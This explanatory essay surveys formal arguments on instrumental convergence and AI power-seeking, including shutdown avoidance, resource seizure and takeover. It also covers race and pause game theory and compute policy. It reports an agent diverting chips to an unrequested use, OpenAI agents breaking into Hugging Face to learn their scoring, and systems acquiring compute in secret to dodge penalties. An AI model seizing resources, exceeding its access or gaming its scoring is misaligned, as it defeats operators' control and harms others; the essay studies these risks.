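A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this idea instrumental convergence. Acquiring computing power is a plausible example, because a system could use it to run faster or longer. It could use other resources for backups and defences.

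Even a modest goal might create unlimited demand for resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to repeatedly check its work and correct any mistakes. Suppose it is initially 99% sure of success and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If checking has no downside for the agent, another check is always worthwhile. If each check is as bad for the agent as losing 0.05 percentage points, it stops after two.

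Bostrom accepts that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get them or that competes with others of similar power. Both conditions hold for AI systems in 2026, since chips are expensive and their owners defend them. Bostrom was mainly concerned with a superintelligent system that faces no serious opposition.

### What the formal models prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into theorems. In the paper's model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its options there depend on the resources it assigns to that region. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and always finds the plan with the highest total.

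Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, and some plan there returns all the resources it uses plus some more. Building solar panels is such a plan, because they eventually repay the energy that went into making them. If the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from that region. This remains true for an agent that cares about the region somewhat, as long as

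gain elsewhere from the region's resources > the most that the region's condition can matter to the agent.

If the agent values the region's best condition 10 points above its worst, and the region's resources would add 15 points if used elsewhere, every best plan takes some of those resources, though the theorem doesn't determine how much.

In a toy example, the agent takes almost everything. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in its own region and is indifferent to its neighbour's. Suppose each region has four bits and the agent's are all 0. Using only its own region, the agent has to destroy two bits to flip the other two, so it ends with two 1s. If it destroys the neighbour's four bits instead, it ends with four 1s. An agent that also values 1s in the neighbour's region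 still sets the neighbour's bits to 1 or destroys them, regardless of what the neighbour would have preferred.

The agent in these theorems knows exactly what each action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that real systems must rely on approximations, so the theorems describe what a sufficiently powerful system would do if it could find a way. They don't show when a particular system would start doing it.

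Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied how common power-seeking is among possible goals. They used a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best total reward from the state − reward of the state itself).

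Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown an agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of such a number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there picks the better one, so its power is 2/3. With n such states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

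Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where the agent can be destroyed or shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their main proof uses symmetry. Suppose going left leads to shutdown, and going right lets the agent choose among three lasting states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of the four, swapping the rewards of shutdown and a state on the right gives a reward function that makes going right best. With random rewards, the best of the four states is on the right three times out of four.

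The theorem by Turner and colleagues supports the claim that AI systems would avoid shutdown more strongly than the claim that they would gather hardware without end. With random rewards, going from one option to nine raises power from 0.5 to 0.9, but going from 99 to 999 raises it only from 0.99 to 0.999. The theorem also concerns optimal policies for most reward functions, whereas developers train imperfect systems on rewards they choose. Turner and colleagues leave the extension to trained policies for later work. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that theorems of this kind lend little support to fears of catastrophe.

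### When more power is the better choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, needed weaker assumptions about goals. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes. It maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Each strategy gives the agent a "lottery", a set of probabilities for the outcomes, and a position confers more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney tried four definitions of "wider":

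| How the stronger position compares with the weaker | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and more | Probably chooses the stronger position |
| It extends the range in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the stronger position |
| It offers all the same lotteries and more, once some outcomes trade places | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger position as the weaker |
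| It extends the range in every direction, once some outcomes trade places | Probably chooses the stronger position |

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute can expand what an agent can do in every direction, because they make it more likely to succeed at whatever it attempts. An agent would then accept at least a small risk to get them. But Tarsney calls this an idealisation, since most real choices close off some possibilities, as when a system spends money on chips and can't spend it on anything else.

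Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one such agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that finds only one outcome bad should take the veto, which guarantees a good result, because the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that finds only one outcome good should take the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

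The hardware an AI system would seek can depend on its goal. A system that mainly has to avoid shutdown might prefer backups on many cheap machines, while one that has to solve a single very hard problem might prefer one large cluster. Without knowing the goal, we can't tell which would give the system more power to achieve it.

The prediction that an AI system will seek power is firmer when the system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. An agent with almost any goal would prefer that position to the alternatives. Tarsney thinks the argument may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a world with many strong competitors, where pursuing power is risky and requires sacrifices.

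### Useful to have, costly to pursue

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to have to what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

The same calculation applies to an AI system that considers taking chips. Suppose it has an 80% chance of finishing its task with the chips it has, and would have a 90% chance with more. If it tries to take more and fails, its operators stop it and the task fails too. It should try only if

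chance of getting the chips × 90% > 80%,

so the attempt would have to succeed at least 89% of the time. If the system had only a 10% chance of finishing with its own chips, an attempt that succeeded 12% of the time would be good enough. The incentive to take hardware is therefore strongest for a system with a task it can hardly do with what it has.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, which can be about anything, including how the agent gets its results. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, so it is no more likely to prefer gathering resources than leaving them alone. If the agent only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, gathering resources would just slow it down.

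Gallow finds some biases when one choice leads to another. An agent is more likely to leave itself further choices, and in many cases to keep its present desires. It also tends to favour plans that leave less to chance. None of these is a bias towards resources themselves, although extra hardware might give the agent further choices.

These results appear to contradict Tarsney's mostly because the two define outcomes differently. In Tarsney's clearest case, an agent with more chips can still reach every outcome it could have reached without them. Gallow lets the agent care about whether it took the chips, so a world in which it took them never counts as the same outcome as one in which it didn't. An agent with random desires is as likely to dislike taking chips as to like it. Tarsney also discusses such attitudes, and suggests that likes and dislikes might cancel out and leave power with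 a slight overall advantage.

Companies train AI systems on tasks that customers pay for, many of which go better with more compute, and they also try to train the systems not to steal or deceive. Whether a system seeks hardware depends on how both parts of the training turn out. A theorem about random goals can't settle this, because companies don't give AI systems random goals. Gallow calls for careful empirical work on the desires that AI systems are likely to have.

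### Gans's model of power as an investment

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) examines an AI system that must use resources to gain the ability to take more. Its only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of a harmless-sounding goal that might lead a system to take everything.

In Gans's model, each person has a strength between 0 and 1, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and weaker people can't join forces. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always turn more resources into more paperclips, it takes everything.

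Gans then assumes that the AI has to develop both of these advantages. A paperclip factory has no use for most resources, so the AI uses some of the resources it has to find ways to use others. It stops when devoting one more unit to this search would make only one more unit usable.

The AI also starts with no strength and has to buy it. If reaching strength y costs c(y), then

resources left for paperclips = holdings of everyone weaker than y − c(y).

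The AI keeps adding strength as long as the next-strongest person's holdings are worth more than the extra strength it needs to take them. If this is true for everyone up to the strongest person, the AI takes everyone's holdings.

Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly over all levels of strength, and the AI uses c(y) = 100y² units to reach strength y. It stops at a strength of 0.5, where it uses 25 units to take 50 and has 25 left. If c(y) falls by 60%, to 40y², every further step is worthwhile, so the AI takes all 100 units, has 60 left, and leaves people with nothing.

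The AI must also carry out each step using resources it has already taken, so the first step must require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose the AI could begin by persuading people or trading services with them.

It looks hard for an AI system to build up computing hardware by robbing weak targets first and using the takings to rob stronger ones. The people who are easiest to rob own hardly any AI chips, and companies with hundreds of thousands of chips are much harder to rob. The system would therefore have to become powerful before it could take many chips, without early thefts to help it. It could gain that power by earning money, which agents working alone have mostly failed to do, or by using the chips its developer already lets it run on.

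### A system with its own control problem

Gans argues that even an AI system that could benefit from power might not pursue it. This argument depends on the assumptions that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power.

The paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on a helper that pursues power. The helper would be stronger, have different interests, and want more than the paperclip AI could protect, so under Gans's definition the paperclip AI would have a control problem, just as people have with AI. It foresees that the helper would take everything and leave nothing for paperclips, so it never switches the helper on. It does create research helpers, because they have no power to seize its resources. It gets everything else through voluntary trade.

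Gans argues that the paperclip AI could not rely on programming its helper to hand over what it takes, because the helper could never be certain its job was done. The helper would keep accumulating power in case it needed more, using resources that could have gone into paperclips, and the paperclip AI would be too weak to stop it.

The proof assumes the helper is certain to take everything. Suppose the paperclip AI can make a million paperclips with what it has, 100 million with a loyal helper, and none with a disloyal one. If it maximises the expected number of paperclips, it should switch the helper on whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1%. The gamble is even more attractive if the AI's operators are about to shut it down, since it would then make few paperclips without the helper.

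The argument also applies poorly to hardware. An AI system doesn't need a more powerful helper to use 10,000 more chips, because it can run more copies of itself. The copies have the same weights, so they should have much the same tendencies, although they may work against each other if they receive conflicting instructions. Gans concedes that the argument fails if a system can improve itself and keep its original goals. In that case the earlier model applies, and the system may take everything.

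AI research helpers would probably not be harmless either. An AI skilled enough at software to improve other AI systems could probably also find security flaws and use them to take resources from others.

Gans's reasoning is more convincing when applied to a system that is considering training a successor. If the system couldn't verify the successor's goals, it would have a good reason not to train one, just as people do. But it would then have a stronger reason to seek hardware, because running more copies of itself would be the safer way to grow.

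### Trade in place of seizure

Some critics of Omohundro's argument reply that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems would behave well out of self-interest. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only when trade brings it more than taking resources would. They think it is reasonable to expect trade as long as the system isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

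In the invented theft figures, stealing chips cost slightly more than renting them for a small group with $1 million to lose, but much less than renting for an AI system with nothing to lose except the chips. A system with $1 million in savings and contracts at stake would face the same costs as the group, so renting would be cheaper.

Gans suggests that AIs might gain more from the protection of property rights than from getting around them. Letting AI systems own property might therefore make some of them safer, though it would also give them money to buy hardware. Omohundro recommends both cooperative goals and enforced laws, like those that keep most human sociopaths from causing harm.

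A system that trades only because trading serves its goals will stop when something else serves them better. Bostrom warns against relying on such motives because a system that had always cooperated could turn on people as soon as its situation changed. This could happen, for example, if breaking into data centres became much easier.

Gans also concludes that people can't be worse off if a paperclip AI gets all its resources through voluntary trade. That is true of the people it trades with, but others could still be worse off. A system that rented a million chips would raise the rent for everyone else, as AI companies did in 2026. Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any suggestion, each has complete power over the pizza order. But two users can't have the full capacity of the same chip at the same time.

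### What AI systems have done

An AI system may seek hardware to complete an assigned task, in which case its demand should end with the task. Or it may have a standing goal of gathering resources, which would persist from one task to the next and appear even when more resources don't help. There is some evidence that AI systems seek resources, but little that they have such a standing goal.

A team affiliated with Alibaba reported that an agent in training diverted chips to a use that nobody had requested. This may not reflect a lasting goal, because training involves a lot of trial and error. Stronger evidence of such a goal would be an agent that diverted chips across unrelated tasks, or that tried to keep them when its operators wanted them back.

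In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how they were scored. This fits the idea of instrumental goals well, since information is one of the things Bostrom expected agents to seek. The agents used other people's computers to do well on a test they had been given, not mainly to acquire hardware.

If training teaches an agent to seek high scores on every task, it may look for extra access or computing power whenever they would help. Over many tasks, its behaviour could be hard to distinguish from that of a system with a persistent goal.

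Agents with an explicit goal of getting resources have sometimes done very little to pursue it, such as those that spent most of the Bottleneck Labs money-making trial waiting. A strong, general drive to acquire resources should have produced more activity, although the agents may not have known what to do.

How much hardware a system seeks for an assigned task depends on how much its developer deducts from its score for compute. Suppose one chip-hour gives the system a 20% chance of success and each tenfold increase adds 30 percentage points, roughly the pattern of OpenAI's o1 on a school mathematics contest. If success earns 100 points and each chip-hour loses one, the system gets its highest average score by using 13 chip-hours, which gives it a 53% chance of success. If each chip-hour loses only 0.2 points, the best amount rises to 65 chip-hours, with a 74% chance of success.

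If using compute carries no penalty, a system with a finite task gains from every extra chip-hour until success is certain. During the task, it therefore seeks compute much as a system with an ongoing goal would. A developer can reduce this incentive by penalizing compute use, but only for compute it can measure. If the penalty doesn't cover chips the system obtains in secret, those chips become more attractive.

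## Rivals, restraint and the decision to scale

A developer with doubts about its system could pause its expansion, but its rivals might overtake it meanwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models this problem for two countries that each choose whether to pause AI development or press ahead. The same payoffs can describe two developers, A and B, that each choose whether to expand. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

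| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A expands | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B holds back, A gets 3.2 by expanding and 2.5 by holding back. If B expands, A gets 1.0 by expanding and 0.6 by holding back. A does better by expanding in both cases, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both expand and get 1.0 each, although they would each get 2.5 if both held back.

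In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each side and control over the resulting technology is worth 4. The two sides share control equally if they make the same choice. Expanding costs 0.8 and holding back costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if neither side expands, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Expanding alone is therefore worth

(1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

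Gan chose these values for illustration, so they show how a race can arise but not how likely one is.

### When holding back becomes the better choice

A large lead reduces the disadvantage of waiting. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, because about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that contribution disappears as the gap closes. If A can wait without losing its half of the control, its payoff from waiting while B expands is 2.2 instead of 0.6, which is better than racing. But A would still get more by expanding while B waits (3.2 instead of 2.5).

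In practice, AI developers have only short leads over their rivals. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November 2026 to January to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this six-week delay "very substantial" because the top American developers are usually within a few months of each other and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than a year.

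A high enough shared danger also changes the table. Suppose the risk when only one developer expands is 34% instead of 20%. If B holds back, A then does no better by expanding than by holding back too, because a catastrophe would destroy A's winnings. Slightly above 34%, both developers would hold back if each trusted the other to do so, but without that trust they would still race.

If only the risk of a two-sided race rises, the result is less reassuring. Once that risk exceeds 53%, A would rather wait than join a race that B has already started, so each developer has a reason to move first and hope that the other waits. In either case, the developers' choices depend on how dangerous they believe expansion to be. A developer that puts the risk at 5% still has a strong incentive to race.

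Observable commitments work even when neither side trusts the other. Suppose both have promised to hold back, and each would resume expanding if it caught the other cheating. Cheating then pays 3.2 if it goes unnoticed and 1.0 if it doesn't. With a chance p of discovery, keeping the promise is better when

2.5 > 3.2 − 2.2p,

which holds if p is above 32%. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every breach to make cheating unattractive, although a developer that cheated anyway would usually succeed.

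The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a possible way to detect breaches, which Amodei proposed in September 2026. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could check whether it was following its stated practices. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have since given evaluators less than full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Commitments also have to cover everyone who could win the race. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part.

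### Shutting out rivals through the price of chips

A developer can also hurt its rivals by using chips better than they do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that as the best models earn more per chip, chip prices will rise and developers with no revenue will find it much harder to catch up.

Suppose customers pay $30 for a task that takes the leader's model one chip-hour and a rival's model two. The leader earns $30 per chip-hour and the rival $15. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour for an H100, both make a profit. If demand pushes the rent up to $20, the leader still makes $10 per chip-hour but the rival loses $5. The leader can cause this without intending to, by buying chips as long as they are worth more to it than they cost.

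Expensive chips also let the leader charge more for a better model. A customer who chooses the weaker model wastes an hour of chip time per task, which costs $2.74 when chips are $2.74 an hour and $20 when they are $20 an hour. Patel compares this to the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to a good and a poor product makes the good one relatively cheaper.

So far, rents are far below $20, and some fell in November. High prices would also do little to exclude a company with other income, such as Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Start-ups that have to raise money before they can earn any are the developers most at risk.

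Having fewer rivals would make an agreement easier to negotiate, but it would also increase the gain from breaking it. If control is worth 6 instead of 4 in Gan's example, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises from 32% to 44%.

Hanson has long doubted that one project could get far ahead of all the others. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Overcoming Bias, he objected to the idea that a project with a tiny share of the world's resources could take over the world within weeks, because it would have to innovate faster than all other projects combined. Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills, so a project would need to improve hundreds or thousands of components. He sees no single discovery that would improve them all. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, other projects also benefit. A project that keeps its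 advances secret gives up the revenue from selling them.

The project's initial share matters a great deal here. If a project starts with a share s of the world's research capacity, it matches everyone else combined after

years = ln((1 − s)/s) ÷ ln(project's growth ÷ growth of the rest).

Suppose a project triples its computing capacity each year while the rest of the world doubles its own. If it starts with 1% of the world's capacity, it will take 11 years to match everyone else combined. If it starts with 20%, it will take about three and a half. To get from 1% to parity in a month, it would have to expand its capacity about a hundredfold, even if no one else added any.

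Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against a small, secret project. A leading developer starts with a much larger share, and it can slow the others by outbidding them for chips, a possibility Hanson doesn't consider in his review. The leads between American developers are short, though, which still supports his view that advances spread quickly.

### Would a pause make later expansion more dangerous?

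Some people have argued that developers should scale as fast as they can because it is safer. If the best AI systems always use most of the hardware that could run them, no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of fast copies. People encounter each new level of ability while it is still expensive and rare, so they have time to adapt. Factories would keep making chips during a pause in scaling. If the world's AI hardware continued to triple each year, there would be nine times as much after a two-year pause, and developers could skip several generations of models that would have given some warning of what was coming.

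Some supporters of a pause share this worry. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours an international agreement to slow down, has warned that unused compute could make AI progress very fast once the agreement ended.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. Chimpanzee-like ancestors evolved into humans gradually, but too fast for other animals to adapt meaningfully. Similarly, an AI system that needed a large part of the world's hardware might be clever enough to find algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run a thousand copies, each faster than the original. Using all the hardware beforehand wouldn't prevent this, because the sudden increase would come from the system's own discoveries.

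They also point out that hardware may become available for other work when training ends. In the earlier example, a training cluster can do the work of thousands of people or more, so this effect could be large even if developers have never paused.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to how the extra time would be used. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what their designers want, and they doubt that encountering a series of ever more capable systems as early as possible would teach people how. This is a weaker objection to scaling gradually, because researchers do learn from the systems they have. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, though that is also a reason to spend longer studying each one.

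The overhang argument also depends on chipmakers investing as much during a pause as they would without one. AI developers are major customers of the chip industry, and most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research, training and internal use. If that demand disappeared, chipmakers would build fewer factories and spend less on new designs. Scaling now instead pays for factories that will still be there when a more capable system arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and later rushed to build far more hardware.

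Chip production would respond slowly, however. Developers have already signed contracts for years of capacity, most of Anthropic's commitments are firm, and customers would keep paying for existing models. A one-year pause might therefore reduce the supply of chips very little, while a five-year pause could reduce it a lot. If hardware grew only 1.2-fold a year during a two-year pause, there would be 1.4 times as much at the end as at the start, instead of nine times as much.

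Customers would use most of those chips during a pause, leaving few idle. Developers could still move the chips to a new system afterwards.

### Slowing down while hardware grows

A developer that slows down usually gets more hardware in the meantime, which can make the delay safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a single developer during the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. Both figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that other forecasts of the risk are lower, including medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers.

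Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, somewhat faster than the threefold annual growth of the leading companies. At full speed, the developer uses half its compute for research into stronger models. If it waits a year, it has four times as much compute, so it can follow the same research path with one eighth of it. It then reaches each level of ability a year late but has far more compute for other purposes.

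In the safest plan Gan considers, the developer uses all its compute for safety research in the first year. It then repeats the full-speed research path with 12.5% of its compute and uses the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes.

Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value of AI services in the first two years and 13% of the value over five years. A developer with large fixed payments, such as Anthropic, could hardly survive this delay on its own.

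A less drastic plan starts with seven and a half months of safety research. The developer then uses 21% of its compute for stronger models, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. The risk is again 8%, and customers lose 4.1% of five-year value. But this plan meets Gan's limit on monthly risk only if safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity. Both plans also assume that lessons from early models still protect people from later ones.

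Contrary to the overhang worry, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points in Gan's model, even if safety research achieves nothing. The extra hardware lets the developer pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer is then waiting with a dangerous model already in use.

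The result depends on Gan's assumption that each step to a more capable model carries the same risk whether it takes a week or a year. If people need time to notice problems, a faster step is riskier, and the hardware built up during a pause could make things worse.

Growing hardware is less helpful when two rivals have agreed to pause, because it also makes cheating faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower starts six months behind and both sides stop research on stronger models. The gap in ability stays the same, but the later the follower starts cheating, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to reach the leader's level. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect cheating and respond, so inspectors must work harder.

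Each side gains 1.5 more from joint restraint than from racing, so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. The agreement fails when the necessary monitoring costs more than that.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Payoff after monitoring costs (a race pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

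In this example, the agreement can last until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. A verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research extends the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement ends at month 10.9.

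An agreement is harder between close rivals. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost, though one could at least begin if that cost were halved.

A more dangerous race doesn't always make the agreement stronger. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those of the 75% scenario, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to respond doesn't deter it from cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

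These dates are examples, not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs. Gan also treats a temporary lead as decisive and takes the growth of compute as given. If a pause reduced chip orders, compute would grow more slowly and the agreement could last longer.

### Which incentive each policy changes

A tax on compute raises the cost of the last chip, while a cap directly limits the number of chips. In the engineer-on-a-chip example, the first chip earns 15 times its rent. Suppose a tax doubles the cost of a chip, or a cap stops competing developers at 10 times the starting quantity.

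| Demand elasticity | Expansion with no rule | Expansion with the tax | Value of the last chip under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 times | 2.7 times | cap has no effect |
| 1 | 15 times | 7.5 times | 1.5 times its rent |
| 2 | 225 times | 56 times | 4.7 times its rent |

A government that doesn't know the elasticity of demand can't predict how far developers will expand under a tax. It can under a cap, but a cap gives developers a strong reason to cheat when demand is elastic. A tax also does little while factories can't increase output, and mostly reduces the profits of chipmakers and chip owners.

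A government could instead limit the share of compute used for research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that developers use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. Developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to discourage them from disguising capabilities research as safety research. A company that did this would pay the full cost of research that its competitors could also use.

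Limiting the share of chips that a developer may use for research doesn't remove its incentive to buy hardware. The developer in the earlier example wanted 160,000 chips for customers and 90,000 for research. If research may use only 5% of the total, the developer wants about 198,000 chips for customers and 10,000 for research, a cut of almost nine tenths in research chips. It runs more chips for customers than it otherwise would because every 19 of them allow it one more research chip.

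**Limits on new systems in research.** The AI Futures Project also proposes that developers use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would make research chips less valuable for a time after each advance, giving developers a reason to use them to serve customers instead. It would also give the public access to a new model before that model helps build its successor. The limit matters most if AI greatly speeds up research, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as research.

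In November 2026, Amodei proposed a shorter wait. As VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe it in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend that period. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, and that Amodei compares the proposed wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

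The comparison fits because the wait matters most when each generation of AI arrives quickly. Suppose the first generation takes six months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Six generations would take just under 12 months. A 90-day wait after each of the first five would add 15 months, while a 14-day wait would add just over two. The actual delay would be shorter, since developers could continue research with older models. They could also keep buying chips and running more copies for customers during the wait.

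Researchers disagree about when a slowdown is most useful. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when AI systems are more dangerous and can also help more with safety research. In Gan's model of two countries, a late slowdown can raise the worldwide risk of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing, because the follower catches up just as both have very dangerous systems. In the model, a limit on monthly risk reduces the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. Restricting research to older models raises the worldwide chance to 87%. Fixed shares of 5% for research and 25% for safety spread the delay over the whole period and reduce the worldwide chance to 41%.

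These figures apply only if the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the follower continues, the worldwide risk is still 86% with fixed shares. Domestic limits are therefore much more worthwhile if they bring rivals into an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes encouraging this by barring countries without certified rules for advanced AI from importing advanced chips. A government that wanted more hardware would then have a reason to accept restraint.

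If developers are liable for the damage their systems cause, expansion becomes less profitable as it becomes more dangerous, and no official has to choose the right number of chips. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an expansion would earn $3 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the expansion isn't worth the risk. But a company worth $100 billion can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $1 billion and it has a reason to proceed. Liability therefore deters catastrophes less well than ordinary accidents, also because there may be no court left to award damages after a catastrophe.

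Amodei wants liability in addition to regulation, and only for companies that fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough on its own.

Others want to remove the incentive to build more powerful AI altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first.

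### The charge that rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford. Risk assessments and audits have fixed costs. If these costs came to $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its annualised revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it.

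The charge is weaker against a waiting period, because the developer with the best model loses the most by waiting to use it, and its rivals can catch up in the meantime. A rule that applied only to models that advance the frontier would also spare most start-ups, though it could still discourage a new company from trying to overtake the leaders.

In September, Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. This concern has some basis in the economics of expansion. In the engineer-on-a-chip example with a demand elasticity of 2, competing sellers expand 225-fold, but developers that jointly maximised their profits would stop at 56-fold and charge twice as much. An agreement to limit the number of copies could therefore make its members richer, whether or not it improved safety. By contrast, a minimum share of compute for customers increases the supply of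 AI work and lowers its price.

Townhall suspected that Amodei's September essay left out product liability because liability would cost Anthropic more than audits. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by opposing any weakening of liability, although a company that took reasonable care would still pay nothing.

Sacks also says the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Exempting those models would protect their makers from the fixed costs. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain.
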